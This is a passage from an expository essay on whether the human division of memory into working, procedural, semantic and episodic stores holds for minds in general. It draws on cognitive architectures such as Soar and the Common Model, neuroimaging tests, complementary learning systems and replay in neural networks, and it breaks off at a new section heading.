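# Which features of human cognitive architecture hold for minds in general

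## What human memory is divided into, and what a cognitive architecture is

Psychologists usually divide human memory into working, procedural, semantic and episodic memory. They arrived at this division through experiments on people, including many with brain damage. Designers of artificial agents have since built versions of these four kinds of memory into their programs. Researchers disagree about how far the division applies beyond humans. Some hold that any capable mind needs separate memory systems in order to learn. Others think the human arrangement is one workable design and that many other kinds of mind are possible. A few doubt that the categories correctly describe even human memory.

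A person learning to drive uses all four. When the instructor says to take the second left after the lights, the learner watches the road while holding that instruction in working memory, the temporary store of what a mind is using at the moment. Working memory holds only a few items (three to five is a common estimate for people), and they fade within seconds unless the learner keeps attending to them.

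Procedural memory is memory for how to do things. After some months, a learner driver finds the biting point of the clutch without thinking, but may be unable to explain to a passenger how to find it. Semantic memory is general knowledge that a person can recall without remembering how they learned it, such as that red means stop or that wet roads lengthen braking distances. Most drivers can state these facts but don't know when they first heard them. Episodic memory is memory of particular past events in their context, such as stalling at a junction in the rain during a first driving lesson. Such a memory comes from a single event rather than from practice. Some authors call a memory episodic only if it also involves a sense of reliving the event. Semantic and episodic memory together make up declarative memory, whose contents a person can put into words.

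### Tulving's and Squire's taxonomies

Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin separated a short-term from a long-term store in 1968, and in 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch recast the short-term store as working memory, which is used for reasoning as well as for holding information. Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 chapter, *Episodic and Semantic Memory*. He pointed out that the standard memory experiment of the time, in which people learn a list of words, barely tests their knowledge of words. A participant who fails to recall "table" still knows what a table is, and has forgotten only that the word was on that list that day.

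In *How Many Memory Systems Are There?* (1985), Tulving added procedural memory and treated semantic memory as a specialised part of it, and episodic memory as a specialised part of semantic memory. An organism could therefore have procedural memory alone, or procedural and semantic memory without episodic memory, but never episodic memory alone. Tulving also tied episodic memory to an awareness of oneself as the person who lived through the event, and the requirement of reliving comes from him.

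Larry Squire's taxonomy grew out of research on amnesia, a field that the patient H.M. had made famous. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Squire reported that amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate, although they remembered the words and the training sessions poorly. They described the result using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. The textbook version of Squire's scheme divides declarative memory into memory for facts and memory for events, both of which depend on the medial temporal lobe, the part of the brain that contains the hippocampus. Nondeclarative memory covers everything else: skills and habits, priming (the easier processing of something recently met), simple conditioning, and basic changes in reflexes such as habituation. These have little in common except that they don't depend on the medial temporal lobe.

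The two schemes overlap but differ in how they relate episodic memory to semantic memory. Tulving described episodic memory as a late addition that rests on semantic memory, whereas Squire treated the two as parallel kinds of memory with a shared anatomical base. Both argued from evidence about brains, mostly human ones, so neither scheme is enough by itself to establish what a mind with a different kind of brain would have to contain.

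### Cognitive architectures and the Common Model

Computer scientists came to similar divisions by trying to build whole minds. A cognitive architecture is the fixed structure of a mind (its memories, processes and connections), as opposed to the knowledge it acquires. For example, a driver's memory is part of the architecture, while the fact that red means stop is knowledge stored in it. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes an architecture as task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge to produce behaviour, and therefore as a general theory of intelligence in the form of software. All agents in Soar, the architecture Laird has worked on since the early 1980s, run on the same program and differ only in their knowledge, whether they control a robot or play a computer game.

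In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published *A Standard Model of the Mind*, which described what they thought such programs had in common. They drew on three architectures: Soar, ACT-R and Sigma. The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues built ACT-R chiefly to model human performance, and Sigma was a newer architecture of Rosenbloom's. The paper's title alluded to the Standard Model of particle physics. After a symposium that autumn, the model was given a more modest name, the Common Model of Cognition.

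The Common Model covers *human-like minds*, meaning minds, natural or artificial, whose structures and processes are substantially similar to those of human cognition. It expressly excludes systems that reach human-level intelligence in a sufficiently inhuman way. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) later put the boundary at minds similar enough to ours for the same kind of model to fit them at the chosen level of abstraction. The restriction is sensible for a consensus document, but it means that a highly capable agent with no declarative memory need not count against the model, because the agent could be classed as not human-like. Agreement on the Common Model is therefore weak evidence about minds in general.

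The Common Model has five components: working memory, procedural long-term memory, declarative long-term memory, perception and motor control. Sixteen assumptions describe how they work. Rosenbloom and colleagues call the model abstract, "radically incomplete" and not directly executable, meaning that one can run architectures that conform to it but not the model itself.

### One cycle, step by step

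Working memory is the central component. It represents the agent's present situation and goals, and it has a reserved area, or buffer, for each of the other components except procedural memory. Procedural memory can read all of working memory, and consists of rule-like structures, each with conditions and an action. The example of the learner driver makes it easy to follow the account of the cycle in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025).

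Suppose a driver heading to the station sees a traffic light turn amber. Perception puts a description of the light into its buffer, so working memory now holds the amber light, the car's speed and the goal of reaching the station. The architecture checks the conditions of the rules in procedural memory against these contents in parallel, and several rules match: one would brake, one would hold the speed, and one would look up how long the car takes to stop. The architecture selects a single action, guided by numbers attached to the rules that reflect how well each has worked before. If it selects the look-up, the action writes a request into the buffer of declarative memory and the cycle ends. The cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in a human, and in this case it doesn't change the car's speed.

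Declarative memory now searches for an item that fits the request, favoring recent or often used items, and puts what it finds into its buffer. Because the stopping distance is now part of the situation, a different rule fits best on the next cycle, and its action writes a braking command into the motor buffer. As a side effect, the system learns, so the rule that led to a safe stop gains value and the fact becomes a little easier to retrieve.

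A cycle of 50 milliseconds allows about twenty deliberate acts a second. The model has no separate module for planning, and anything longer than one act, from parking a car to proving a theorem, is a chain of cycles. Each cycle responds only to what working memory contains at that instant.

The word "procedural" has a broader meaning in cognitive architectures than in psychology. Psychologists use it for skills such as operating a clutch, while in a cognitive architecture it covers the rules that select every action, including the internal act of trying to remember something. A patient with damaged procedural memory drives badly, but an agent that lost its procedural memory could not even try to retrieve anything from its declarative memory.

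Laird uses a small puzzle to show how the memory stores interact. Someone asks an agent to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person named by the new word. Language rules parse the request and retrieve the meanings of the words from semantic memory. A visual module rotates the image and recognises "MOM". The agent then retrieves the identity of the mother's sister from semantic memory and the last time it saw her from episodic memory. Rules in procedural memory start each step, and each result passes through working memory to the next step.

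Soar also divides the cycle more finely than the Common Model requires. After the input phase, rules propose possible actions, which Soar calls operators, and other rules evaluate them, all in parallel, until no more rules apply. For instance, if there are three stacked blocks on a table and the goal is to build a tower elsewhere, a single rule proposes three separate unstacking moves, and an evaluation rule can reject any move that would dismantle the finished part of the tower. A fixed procedure then picks one operator, further rules carry it out, and the output phase sends commands to the other modules. When the evaluations conflict or don't settle the choice, Soar registers an impasse and opens a *substate*, a workspace inside working memory where it can reason about the choice, search its memories or simulate moves.

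### Where the three architectures differ

ACT-R and Soar keep procedural and declarative memory separate, but Sigma uses a single long-term memory for both. This memory represents rules and facts in a common format and processes them with one general method. The Common Model's diagram still shows two boxes because Sigma can do what both boxes do. On this point, the consensus covers what a human-like mind must be able to do, and Sigma, one of the model's three founding examples, lacks the separate memories that the diagram seems to depict.

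Laird and colleagues could not agree on whether to separate semantic and episodic memory, and their 2017 model has one undivided declarative memory. Soar has both stores. ACT-R and Sigma have neither as a distinct structure, and according to Laird and colleagues, the undivided declarative memory in these two architectures supports some, but not all, of the functions of episodic memory.

The architectures also differ in working memory. Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord emphasize this difference in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, a critique for the 2017 symposium. They observe that each buffer in ACT-R holds a single chunk of information, and that facts must enter the retrieval buffer one at a time before a rule can test them. Soar's working memory has no fixed limit, and its rules match against all of it. ACT-R also has no equivalent of Soar's substates.

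Bello and Bringsjord raised these differences as part of a complaint about consciousness. They argued that because people are conscious for much of their lives, a model of the human-like mind has to distinguish conscious from unconscious content, a distinction the standard model does not address. The obvious defence is to equate conscious content with whatever working memory makes available to the other modules, but then ACT-R would be conscious of very little at any moment and Soar of a great deal, which is awkward if both are instances of one model. Bello and Bringsjord also anticipated the reply that consciousness is missing only because the field has no consensus about it. They called this a double standard, because researchers also disagree deeply about working memory, which is central to the model.

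Their other complaint was that the claim of convergence needs a formal proof that the architectures agree, which similar box-and-arrow diagrams do not provide. The 2017 paper contained no such proof. As a modest test case, they proposed writing the fact that any number multiplied by one is itself in the notation of each architecture, then proving that the three expressions are logically equivalent.

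This second demand looks misdirected for memory. A proof that ACT-R, Soar and Sigma can all express a fact of arithmetic would show that they can hold the same knowledge, but not whether they store it in one place or three. The worry behind the demand is still sound, because architecture diagrams may use the same label for quite different mechanisms, as Sigma's single store and the different working memories show.

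### Tests against the human brain

Andrea Stocco, a psychologist at the University of Washington, has led a series of attempts to test the model with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind* (Stocco, Laird and colleagues, 2018), the first of these, is based on the premise that whatever holds for all human-like minds must hold for the human brain. The researchers matched each component of the model to a brain region: working memory to part of the prefrontal cortex, declarative memory to the hippocampus and medial temporal lobe, procedural memory to the basal ganglia (a group of nuclei deep in the brain), perception to the visual cortex, and action to the motor cortex. They then applied Dynamic Causal Modelling, a method that estimates how well a proposed wiring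 diagram can reproduce the recorded activity and penalises needless complexity.

The data came from 103 people on four tasks, which ranged from reporting the direction of an arrow among distracting arrows to Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. The study compared the Common Model with two alternatives. In one, the basal ganglia fed straight into the prefrontal cortex and did not regulate what reached it from elsewhere. In the other, every region was linked to every other, as one might expect if the brain had no fixed architecture and rearranged itself for each task. The Common Model was the most probable of the three models in all four data sets, with a posterior probability of at least 0.99.

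In a larger 2021 study, *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues used scans of 200 people on seven tasks to compare the Common Model with six other architectures from the neuroscience literature. In three of these, activity passes through the brain regions in a fixed order from perception to action, while in the other three it all passes through one central hub. The Common Model outperformed all six, both on each task and across the whole set. *The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) repeated the comparison on scans of 168 people at rest, and the Common Model again performed best. However, it closely resembles one of the alternatives. Sibert and colleagues describe it as broadly a hub design with working memory at the hub, plus a direct link between perception and action.

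The Common Model beat six rivals, but this is limited evidence because five regions allow 25 directed links, counting each region's influence on itself, and so more than 33 million possible diagrams. Hake, Sibert and Stocco, in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, therefore inferred the links from the same 200 people's data instead of testing proposed diagrams. They used Granger causality, which counts one region as influencing another if its past activity improves the prediction of the other's present activity. The result matched the Common Model on 22 of the 25 possible links. It also suggested links that the model lacks, directly from perception and from action to long-term memory. Hake and colleagues read these as a possible route for recording episodes, since an agent must store what it saw and did to learn from it later. They caution that the inferred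 diagram varied considerably between tasks, and that merging the results assumes one stable architecture exists.

Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues (2022), in *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, scanned 70 patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the supply of dopamine to the basal ganglia, and 41 other people, all at rest. Across all participants, a model in which the basal ganglia gate signals bound for the prefrontal cortex fitted better than one in which they send signals there directly. This matches the idea that procedural memory controls what enters working memory. The researchers expected weaker gating signals in the patients but found stronger ones, though the patients were on medication during the scans.

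These results support the Common Model as a coarse map of how information flows through the human brain. They provide much less evidence about kinds of memory. Every comparison assumed the same five components, so none could have shown that a component was unnecessary or missing. Each also used a single region for declarative memory, so none could test whether semantic and episodic memory are separate. The three researchers who proposed the model contributed to both the 2018 and the 2021 study.

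### Later revisions

Rosenbloom and colleagues explain that the Common Model includes only what the research community can agree is *necessary* for human-like cognition. Helping to make the model sufficient is not enough to justify adding a component. This standard is hard to meet, as their own proposal shows. They suggested a module for emotion and another that monitors the rest of the system for signs such as surprise or familiarity, partly because emotion affects what people store and retrieve. The idea came out of a 2022 workshop. They later sent the refined version to the participants, first informally and then with a questionnaire, but even that small group did not reach a consensus, so the modules remain a proposal.

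In the 2025 paper, Laird and colleagues reconsider episodic memory. They wanted the model to cover metacognition, an agent's reasoning about its own thinking, and concluded that this requires a record of what working memory contained over time. They describe a one-armed robot that has to put leftovers into a refrigerator. It opens the door, stores one item, closes the door, and repeats this for the next item. When its instructor complains, the robot recalls the sequence from episodic memory, notices that it keeps closing the door just before opening it again, and learns to leave it open while items remain. General knowledge about refrigerators would not have revealed this fault, which lay in the order of events on one occasion.

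So the diagram now shows episodic memory as a separate box, as in Soar. The argument for this change establishes that the robot needs to be able to recover a past sequence of events, but leaves open whether it needs a separate store to do so. The paper's wording, which refers to including the "functionality" of episodic memory, also allows for an agent that gets this ability from somewhere else.

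### Abilities, mechanisms and the senses of "necessary"

The standard way to separate such questions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level specifies what the system does and why, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementational level specifies the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's example was a cash register, which does addition. It could represent the numbers in decimal or binary, with a different procedure for each, and it could run either procedure on metal wheels or transistors.

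Recalling a single event belongs to the computational level. Given a cue, the system returns what happened on a particular occasion, with enough context to tell that occasion from others. Different mechanisms can provide this ability. Soar uses a dedicated store, another agent might keep every fact and event in one store and mark the events with a time, and a forgetful person might consult a diary. A *memory system*, in the sense that matters for the dispute, belongs to the algorithmic level. It is a set of acquisition, retention and retrieval processes with its own rules of operation, and a difference in contents or location alone does not make two systems. The hippocampus and a computer's memory chips belong to the level of implementation. Showing that every capable mind can recall single events would therefore not show that every capable mind has an episodic memory system.

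"Necessary" is also ambiguous. It can mean required by logic. For example, an agent cannot say when it last saw its aunt unless something, inside it or in its surroundings, still carries a trace of the meeting. But very little is logically necessary. An agent with unlimited storage and speed could have all the abilities in the driving example with only one store, by keeping a complete log of its life and working out every answer from the log as needed.

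Real agents have limited time, storage and experience, and these limits may make a feature necessary even if it is not logically necessary. In the Common Model, for example, rules can inspect only working memory and never the long-term stores directly. Laird and colleagues defend this restriction on the ground that it trades complete self-knowledge for efficient processing. Such a feature is necessary only relative to particular limits. If search required little enough computation, the case for a small working memory would be weaker.

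Finally, a feature may be merely what evolution or training usually produces. All vertebrates inherit eyes in which the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit through the retina. The octopus has a good eye with the fibres behind those cells, but someone who had examined only vertebrates might have concluded that every good eye must have a blind spot. The same caution applies to memory, because almost all the evidence for the four categories comes from humans and their close relatives. It also applies to artificial agents whose designers copied the human layout, since their similarity to humans is not evidence that a mind must have that layout.

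## The argument that capable learners need more than one memory system

The usual argument for separate memory systems is that memory has different jobs to do. If two jobs make opposite demands, a mechanism that does one well will do the other badly, so a learner with limited time and storage may need a mechanism for each. Researchers on animal behaviour and human memory made this argument about evolved brains in 1987. In 1995, another group used artificial neural networks to extend it to learning in general.

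### Functional incompatibility

In *The Evolution of Multiple Memory Systems*, Sherry and Schacter (1987) asked whether to expect natural selection to produce a single, increasingly flexible memory system or several specialised ones. They argued that a new system evolves only under *functional incompatibility*, when the properties that make an existing system good at one task make it unfit for another. Otherwise, the existing system handles the new task too. Human memory, for example, copes fairly well with telephone numbers and driving lessons, although it did not evolve for either.

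They illustrated the idea with insect eyes. Most insects have compound eyes, which resolve fine detail but respond slowly, and ocelli, simple eyes that form only a blurred image but register changes in overall brightness very fast. Both help keep the insect level in flight. Insects have both kinds because an eye built for fine detail responds more slowly.

Sherry and Schacter define a memory system by its rules of operation rather than its contents or location. By that standard, a brain that stores faces in one region and places in another has only one kind of memory system if both memories work by the same rules. The definition also allows two systems to share some components, such as a retrieval process.

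Their main animal example compares two things that birds remember. White-crowned sparrows learn the songs they will sing only between about 8 and 56 days after hatching. Swamp sparrows will not learn the phrases of the closely related song sparrow, even when experimenters play them exactly as they play swamp sparrow phrases. After learning, a young swamp sparrow is silent for months but retains what it learned, and it first sings an adult song at about one year old. These features suit the purpose of song, because a male has to attract females of his own species and remember the song through a season in which he rarely hears it.

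Marsh tits and black-capped chickadees may hide several hundred food items in a day, each in a different place, and collect them some days later. Sherry and Schacter considered what would happen if such a bird used its song-learning system to remember its caches. It could remember only certain kinds of hiding place, and only those it had used in its first weeks of life. Because song memories resist change, it would also keep returning to caches it had already emptied, whereas real birds learn to avoid an empty cache after one visit. A bird that stored songs the way it stores caches would fare no better, because it could pick up the songs of other species at any age and its repertoire would keep changing.

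The two systems differ in more than whether they handle sounds or places. Great tits keep learning to recognise their neighbours' songs as adults, long after they have stopped learning songs to sing. Both kinds of learning involve songs, but the rules of learning depend on what the bird will do with them.

This example shows that two memory tasks can make incompatible demands, but it has limited relevance to minds in general, because a mind that doesn't have to learn songs doesn't need a system for learning them. Sherry and Schacter's example from humans and other primates is more general. To acquire a habit or skill, a learner has to find what stays the same across many occasions and discard the rest, but to remember where a predator appeared, it has to keep what was specific to one occasion. They argued that these tasks are incompatible, so separate systems handle them best, and perhaps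 only separate systems can.

Experiments on monkeys suggested that primates have two memory systems. Monkeys with damage to the hippocampus and neighbouring structures learned normally to choose the correct object of a pair over many trials, even with only one trial a day. They did very badly on a task called delayed non-matching to sample, in which a monkey sees an object once and must later choose a different one. Infant monkeys without brain damage showed the same pattern, learning the repeated choices as well as adults did but doing worse on the task that depended on a single presentation.

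These results show that primates can have one ability without the other, but they don't show that a single system could never provide both. Sherry and Schacter acknowledged that a habit learner must begin with fairly detailed information about each occasion to discover what the occasions have in common. They claimed only that it discards the detail afterwards, but an agent with a complete log of its life would not need to do that.

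They also admitted that they had no formal test for incompatibility. Such a test would require descriptions of the memory problem, the system that solves it, and the system that supposedly cannot. Biologists could provide all three for bat wings, where fine capillaries supply the tissue and wide shunts between arteries and veins shed heat, but nobody could yet do so for memory.

### Complementary learning systems and catastrophic interference

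Neural network models offered the kind of detailed description that Sherry and Schacter lacked. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) starts from the observation that damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but leaves older ones intact. It proposes that the hippocampus quickly stores new experiences, while the neocortex gradually learns general structure from them. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) restates the theory as the claim that all intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems". Kumaran and Hassabis, who worked at Google DeepMind, aimed partly to apply the theory to artificial agents.

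The argument depends on how a neural network stores knowledge. The knowledge is in the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, and many facts share the same weights instead of each having a separate entry. A toy network with three weights is enough to show the advantage and disadvantage of sharing.

Suppose the network predicts whether a bird can fly by adding a weight for "bird" to a weight for its species, where a total of 1 means it flies and 0 means it doesn't. After training on robins, the weights for "bird" and "robin" are both 0.5, which add up to the correct answer of 1. For a sparrow, which was not in the training data, the "bird" weight alone gives 0.5, so the network has generalised only halfway.

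Now someone trains the network on penguins. Its first answer is 0.5 and should be 0, so the learning rule subtracts 0.25 from each of two weights, "bird" and "penguin". The penguin answer is now right, but the robin answer has fallen from 1 to 0.75, although the network has received no new information about robins. If training alternates between the two species, the error halves at each switch. The weights settle at one third for "bird", two thirds for "robin" and minus one third for "penguin", which give the right answer for both species.

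In larger networks the damage can be much worse. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a network on the 17 single-digit addition facts that include a one, such as 1+6 and 6+1, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 facts that include a two. After a single pass through the new set, the network got most of the old facts wrong. At first its answers got worse even on 2+1, which was in both sets.

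McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people. In a 1959 experiment, participants had learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that matched the same first words with new partners. The second list interfered with their memory of the first, but they could still recall about half of it. A network trained in the same order lost nearly all of it. The loss of earlier knowledge when a network learns something new quickly came to be known as catastrophic interference.

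One remedy is to make small changes to the weights and mix new examples with old ones. Kumaran and colleagues give two reasons why a network that learns general structure should learn slowly in any case. First, each experience is only one sample of the world, and small adjustments let the network combine many samples into a more accurate estimate. Second, the best value for each weight depends on all the others, and early in training the signals for how to change a weight are weak and noisy.

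Slow learning is a drawback when an animal has to learn from a single event. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole. It needs to avoid the place from then on and can't wait for more encounters to learn this. But if a network made changes big enough to learn about the lion from one encounter, it might damage what it knew about other, harmless animals.

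### The trade-off in numbers

A running average shows the same conflict in its simplest form. After each observation, the learner updates its estimate with a learning rate *a* between 0 and 1:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × new observation

An observation enters the estimate with weight *a*, and every later update multiplies that weight by 1 − *a*. After *n* further observations, its weight is *a*(1 − *a*)^*n*. If the observations are independent and the world is stable, the long-run variance of the estimate is *a*/(2 − *a*) times the variance of the data, because the squared weights sum to *a*/(2 − *a*).

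| | Slow learner (*a* = 0.01) | Fast learner (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimate, as a share of the data's variance | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| Weight of a new event | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the event ten steps later | 0.009 | 0.0005 |

Suppose a bird tracks the nectar at a patch of flowers that yields 50 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The slow learner's estimate typically strays from the true average by about 0.7 units, and the fast learner's by about 5.8. One day hail strips the flowers and the bird finds nothing. If both estimates stood at 50, the slow one drops to 49.5, too little to change the bird's behaviour, while the fast one drops to 25. Ten visits later, the storm still lowers the slow estimate by about 0.45 units and the fast one by about 0.02. Both effects are smaller than the estimates' ordinary fluctuations, so the bird could not tell from either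 number that the storm had happened.

An intermediate rate doesn't solve the problem. An event ten steps old gets the most weight when the rate is 1/11, and even then its weight is only 0.035. A single average can reliably estimate what usually happens or adjust quickly to what has just happened, but it cannot also preserve a record of a particular past event.

The fast learner in this example forgets the storm sooner than the slow one. Fast learning alone is therefore not enough to remember single events. The learner also has to store each event where later events won't overwrite it.

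### Replay and consolidation

In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus gives each experience a distinct code, even when two experiences are similar (pattern separation). It can also recover a whole experience from part of it (pattern completion), so the sight of a watering hole can bring back the memory of a lion seen there. The neocortex uses overlapping codes, which help it to generalise but leave it open to interference.

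The two systems cooperate through *replay*, in which the hippocampus reactivates a stored experience many times, interleaved with others, and the neocortex changes its weights slightly each time. This gradual transfer is called consolidation. McClelland and colleagues found that their models discover the structure in a set of items if they learn each item gradually, interleaved with the others. Replay can provide this interleaving, which real life usually does not.

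Replay also lets a slow learner give more weight to a rare event. In the nectar example, one storm has a weight of only 0.01 for the slow learner. If the bird stored the event and replayed it 50 times, the weight would rise to about 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues describe a child who knows many friendly dogs and then meets an aggressive one. The hippocampus could replay that encounter more often than ordinary ones, so that it counts for more than its frequency would justify. They suggest that the same process could also do harm, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, where a single terrible event may become dominant because it is repeatedly reactivated.

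Researchers have direct evidence of replay in rodents. Some cells in the rat hippocampus fire when the animal is at a particular place. During rest and sleep, these cells fire again in the same order as on a recent journey, but about 20 times faster. When experimenters disrupted the bursts of activity that carry these sequences, the rats consolidated memories less well. Replayed sequences can also favour rewarded places, join parts of separate journeys into a new route, or run through places the animal has seen but never visited.

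Artificial agents have provided a test of the engineering claim. In *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described the Deep Q-Network, an agent that learned to play Atari video games. It stored its most recent million frames of play and trained its network on random samples of them. When the researchers turned this replay off, the agent's score in the game Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10.

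This is good evidence that a store of single experiences can help a slow network learn. But the Deep Q-Network didn't use the store when choosing a move, so it couldn't recall a past event, such as a particular game, to guide its choice.

In episodic control, an alternative to replay, an agent facing a decision looks up similar situations in its memory store and repeats whatever worked best. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) describes a comparison by Zeng and colleagues (2023) of a standard learning algorithm, one with replay and one based on episodic control. Both algorithms with a memory store needed fewer new experiences than the standard one. Episodic control learned fastest, but it explored less and tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions, so replay performed better in the long run. Boyle and Brown suggest that evolution might therefore favour minds that rely on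 episodic control early in learning and on slower methods later.

### Storing detail before its use is known

Another argument for keeping records of single events is that a learner may need them to answer questions it hasn't yet thought to ask. It doesn't need them just to compute an average. Brown (2023) points out in *Episodic Memory and Unrestricted Learning* that a learner can update the mean after each visit to a flower patch and then discard the reading. The result is the same as if it had stored every reading and averaged them at the end.

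But suppose the bird later needs to know whether nectar depends on the distance from the centre of the garden, or whether distance matters more in bright light. It can't work this out from the mean, and if it has discarded its readings, it has to start again. Brown considers three ways to deal with this. The learner could keep its first model and miss everything that model left out. It could fit a very large number of models from the start, which would take a lot of computation and still miss any pattern that none of them included. Or it could begin with a simple model, add variables as it gains experience, and test each new model on past observations. Brown calls the last approach *unrestricted learning*, because no initial choice of models limits what the learner can discover.

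Unrestricted learning needs memories of particular occasions, because a general summary loses variation that a better model might explain. Each memory must also record many details together. A learner with separate lists of nectar levels and light levels could not work out how the two interact without knowing which values occurred together. Because the learner cannot know in advance which details will matter, it has to store many that turn out to be irrelevant.

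Brown's argument is more persuasive as a claim about efficiency than as a claim about what is possible. A learner can use some running totals to answer questions that nobody planned for. Suppose each visit has 20 details apart from the nectar level. About 250 running totals (of the variables, their squares and their products in pairs) are enough to fit any standard linear model later, provided the model only adds up the separate effects of those details. If the model may also include squares and interactions between pairs of details, the learner needs about 11,000 totals. A complete record of a visit takes 21 numbers, so for roughly the first 500 visits the records take up less space than these totals. The learner can also use the records to answer questions about more complicated patterns. A learner with few experiences and many possible questions therefore has good reason to keep episodes,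 while one with a vast number of similar experiences has less reason to.

Brown accepts that episodic memories use a lot of resources and that people often rely on them when a general fact would serve better. For instance, people who have seen a house burn down tend to give a higher estimate of the risk of fire than people who have only read about one. His explanation is that a mind that keeps episodes ready for forming new generalisations will also use them for other tasks because they are available.

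Brown also questions whether the 1995 theory supports the division between episodic and semantic memory. Replay may not require memories that represent particular events as such. As he reads the theory, one system quickly forms short-lived memories while the other holds everything that lasts, including old episodes. An adult's memory of a childhood holiday would then belong with general knowledge in the slow system. Boyle and Brown add that proposals about how episodic memory helps learning have mostly not been tested directly in animals. Damage to the hippocampus tends to slow learning in people and rodents, but that alone doesn't show which learning process was lost.

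### Whether two stores are necessary

The theory has become less rigid since 1995. Kumaran and colleagues made one concession in response to experiments by Dorothy Tse and colleagues, who trained rats to find food in an arena where each flavour indicated a different location. The rats took several weeks to learn the first six pairs of flavour and place. After that, they could learn two new pairs from a single exposure to each, and they still remembered them after the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats trained in one arena did not learn this quickly in an unfamiliar one. Removing the hippocampus just before introducing the new pairs severely impaired learning, so the rats still needed it at the start. But the neocortex had evidently taken over much sooner than the original theory predicted.

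In simulations, a network that had already learned about several animals quickly learned about a new bird that could fly, without losing old knowledge. With the same learning-rate setting, it learned slowly about a bird that swam and did not fly, and needed interleaved practice with the familiar animals. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that how quickly the neocortex learns depends on how well new information fits existing knowledge, so it is not inherently slow. The argument for a second system therefore applies mainly to information that fits poorly.

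Kumaran and colleagues also conceded that the hippocampus can generalise. If people learn that A goes with B and B goes with C, the hippocampus helps them to infer a link between A and C, which they have never seen together. In the model that Kumaran and colleagues favour, the two memories remain separate. A retrieves B, which then serves as a cue to retrieve C. Other researchers think that the hippocampus merges overlapping experiences when it stores them, and the evidence did not settle which account is right. On either account, a system for single experiences can do some of the generalising that the original theory assigned to the neocortex.

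A single store of separate records might therefore be enough. Douglas Hintzman had described a model of this kind, MINERVA 2, in 1986. Every experience leaves its own trace, and a cue activates all the traces at once, with the closest matches responding most strongly. A cue that closely resembles one experience mainly recovers that experience, while a more general cue produces a blend that approximates the typical case. The model thus preserves both the differences between occasions and their common features, which Sherry and Schacter had thought might require separate systems.

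The main objection to this design is that the number of traces grows with every experience, and the system has to compare each cue with all of them. A running average needs only one number, however long the learner lives. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a hippocampal system on its own would run short of capacity and generalise poorly. Their account of inference weakens the point about generalisation, but the limit on capacity remains. That limit may matter much less for an agent with ample storage and fast search than it does for a brain.

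Another option is to keep a single network and protect what it has already learned. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017). After each task, their method estimates how important each weight was for that task and makes the important ones harder to change. Networks trained this way learned several tasks in succession without storing examples from the earlier ones. A network can also rehearse what it knows by generating examples from its own weights, a possibility that Kumaran and colleagues mention for the neocortex. Either method can reduce catastrophic interference without a store of past events, but neither would enable an agent to report what happened on a particular occasion.

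In practice, a learner needs separately addressed records to recall single events, even if it learns at several rates. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut proposed in 1987 that each connection in a network could have two weights, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly and soon fades. Such a network can adapt to recent events while keeping older knowledge. But as the nectar example shows, a fast average also loses individual events as new ones arrive. A learner with enough averages at different rates could in principle calculate the past values, but it would need about as many averages as events, and tiny errors would ruin the result.

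These records can be stored in the same place as shared knowledge. Sherry and Schacter defined systems by their rules, so one network or computer memory could contain two systems if it kept distinct records by one set of rules and built shared knowledge by another. The theory does not establish that intelligent agents need two physical stores. The case is stronger for two ways of handling experience, at least in a learner that must generalise from limited data, respond to single events and limit its storage and search.

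In *Organizing Memories for Generalization in Complementary Learning Systems* (2023), Weinan Sun and colleagues gave a further reason for keeping the two memory systems separate. They modelled the neocortex as a student network that learns from an environment, the teacher, with the help of a notebook that stores individual experiences, as the hippocampus does. Replaying the notebook improved the student's performance on new examples when the environment was predictable, but too much replay in a noisy environment made performance worse, because the student learned accidental details of particular experiences as if they were general rules.

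In Sun and colleagues' model, the best policy was to consolidate an experience only as far as this helped the student to generalise. The predictable part would move to the neocortex, and the rest would stay in the notebook for as long as the agent needed it. In the 1995 theory, the hippocampus was mainly a temporary store whose contents gradually moved to the neocortex. In Sun and colleagues' model, the right amount to transfer depends on how predictable the agent's environment is, so two agents with the same architecture could need to keep very different amounts in the notebook.

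## The argument that the human layout is one design among many

The theory of complementary learning systems applies to a learner with limited storage, limited time and few experiences. Humans fit that description, but other designs might cope with the same limits differently, and some agents may face different limits. Part of the case for this variety is mathematical, because one can define an extremely capable agent that keeps everything in one undivided record.

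### The space of possible minds

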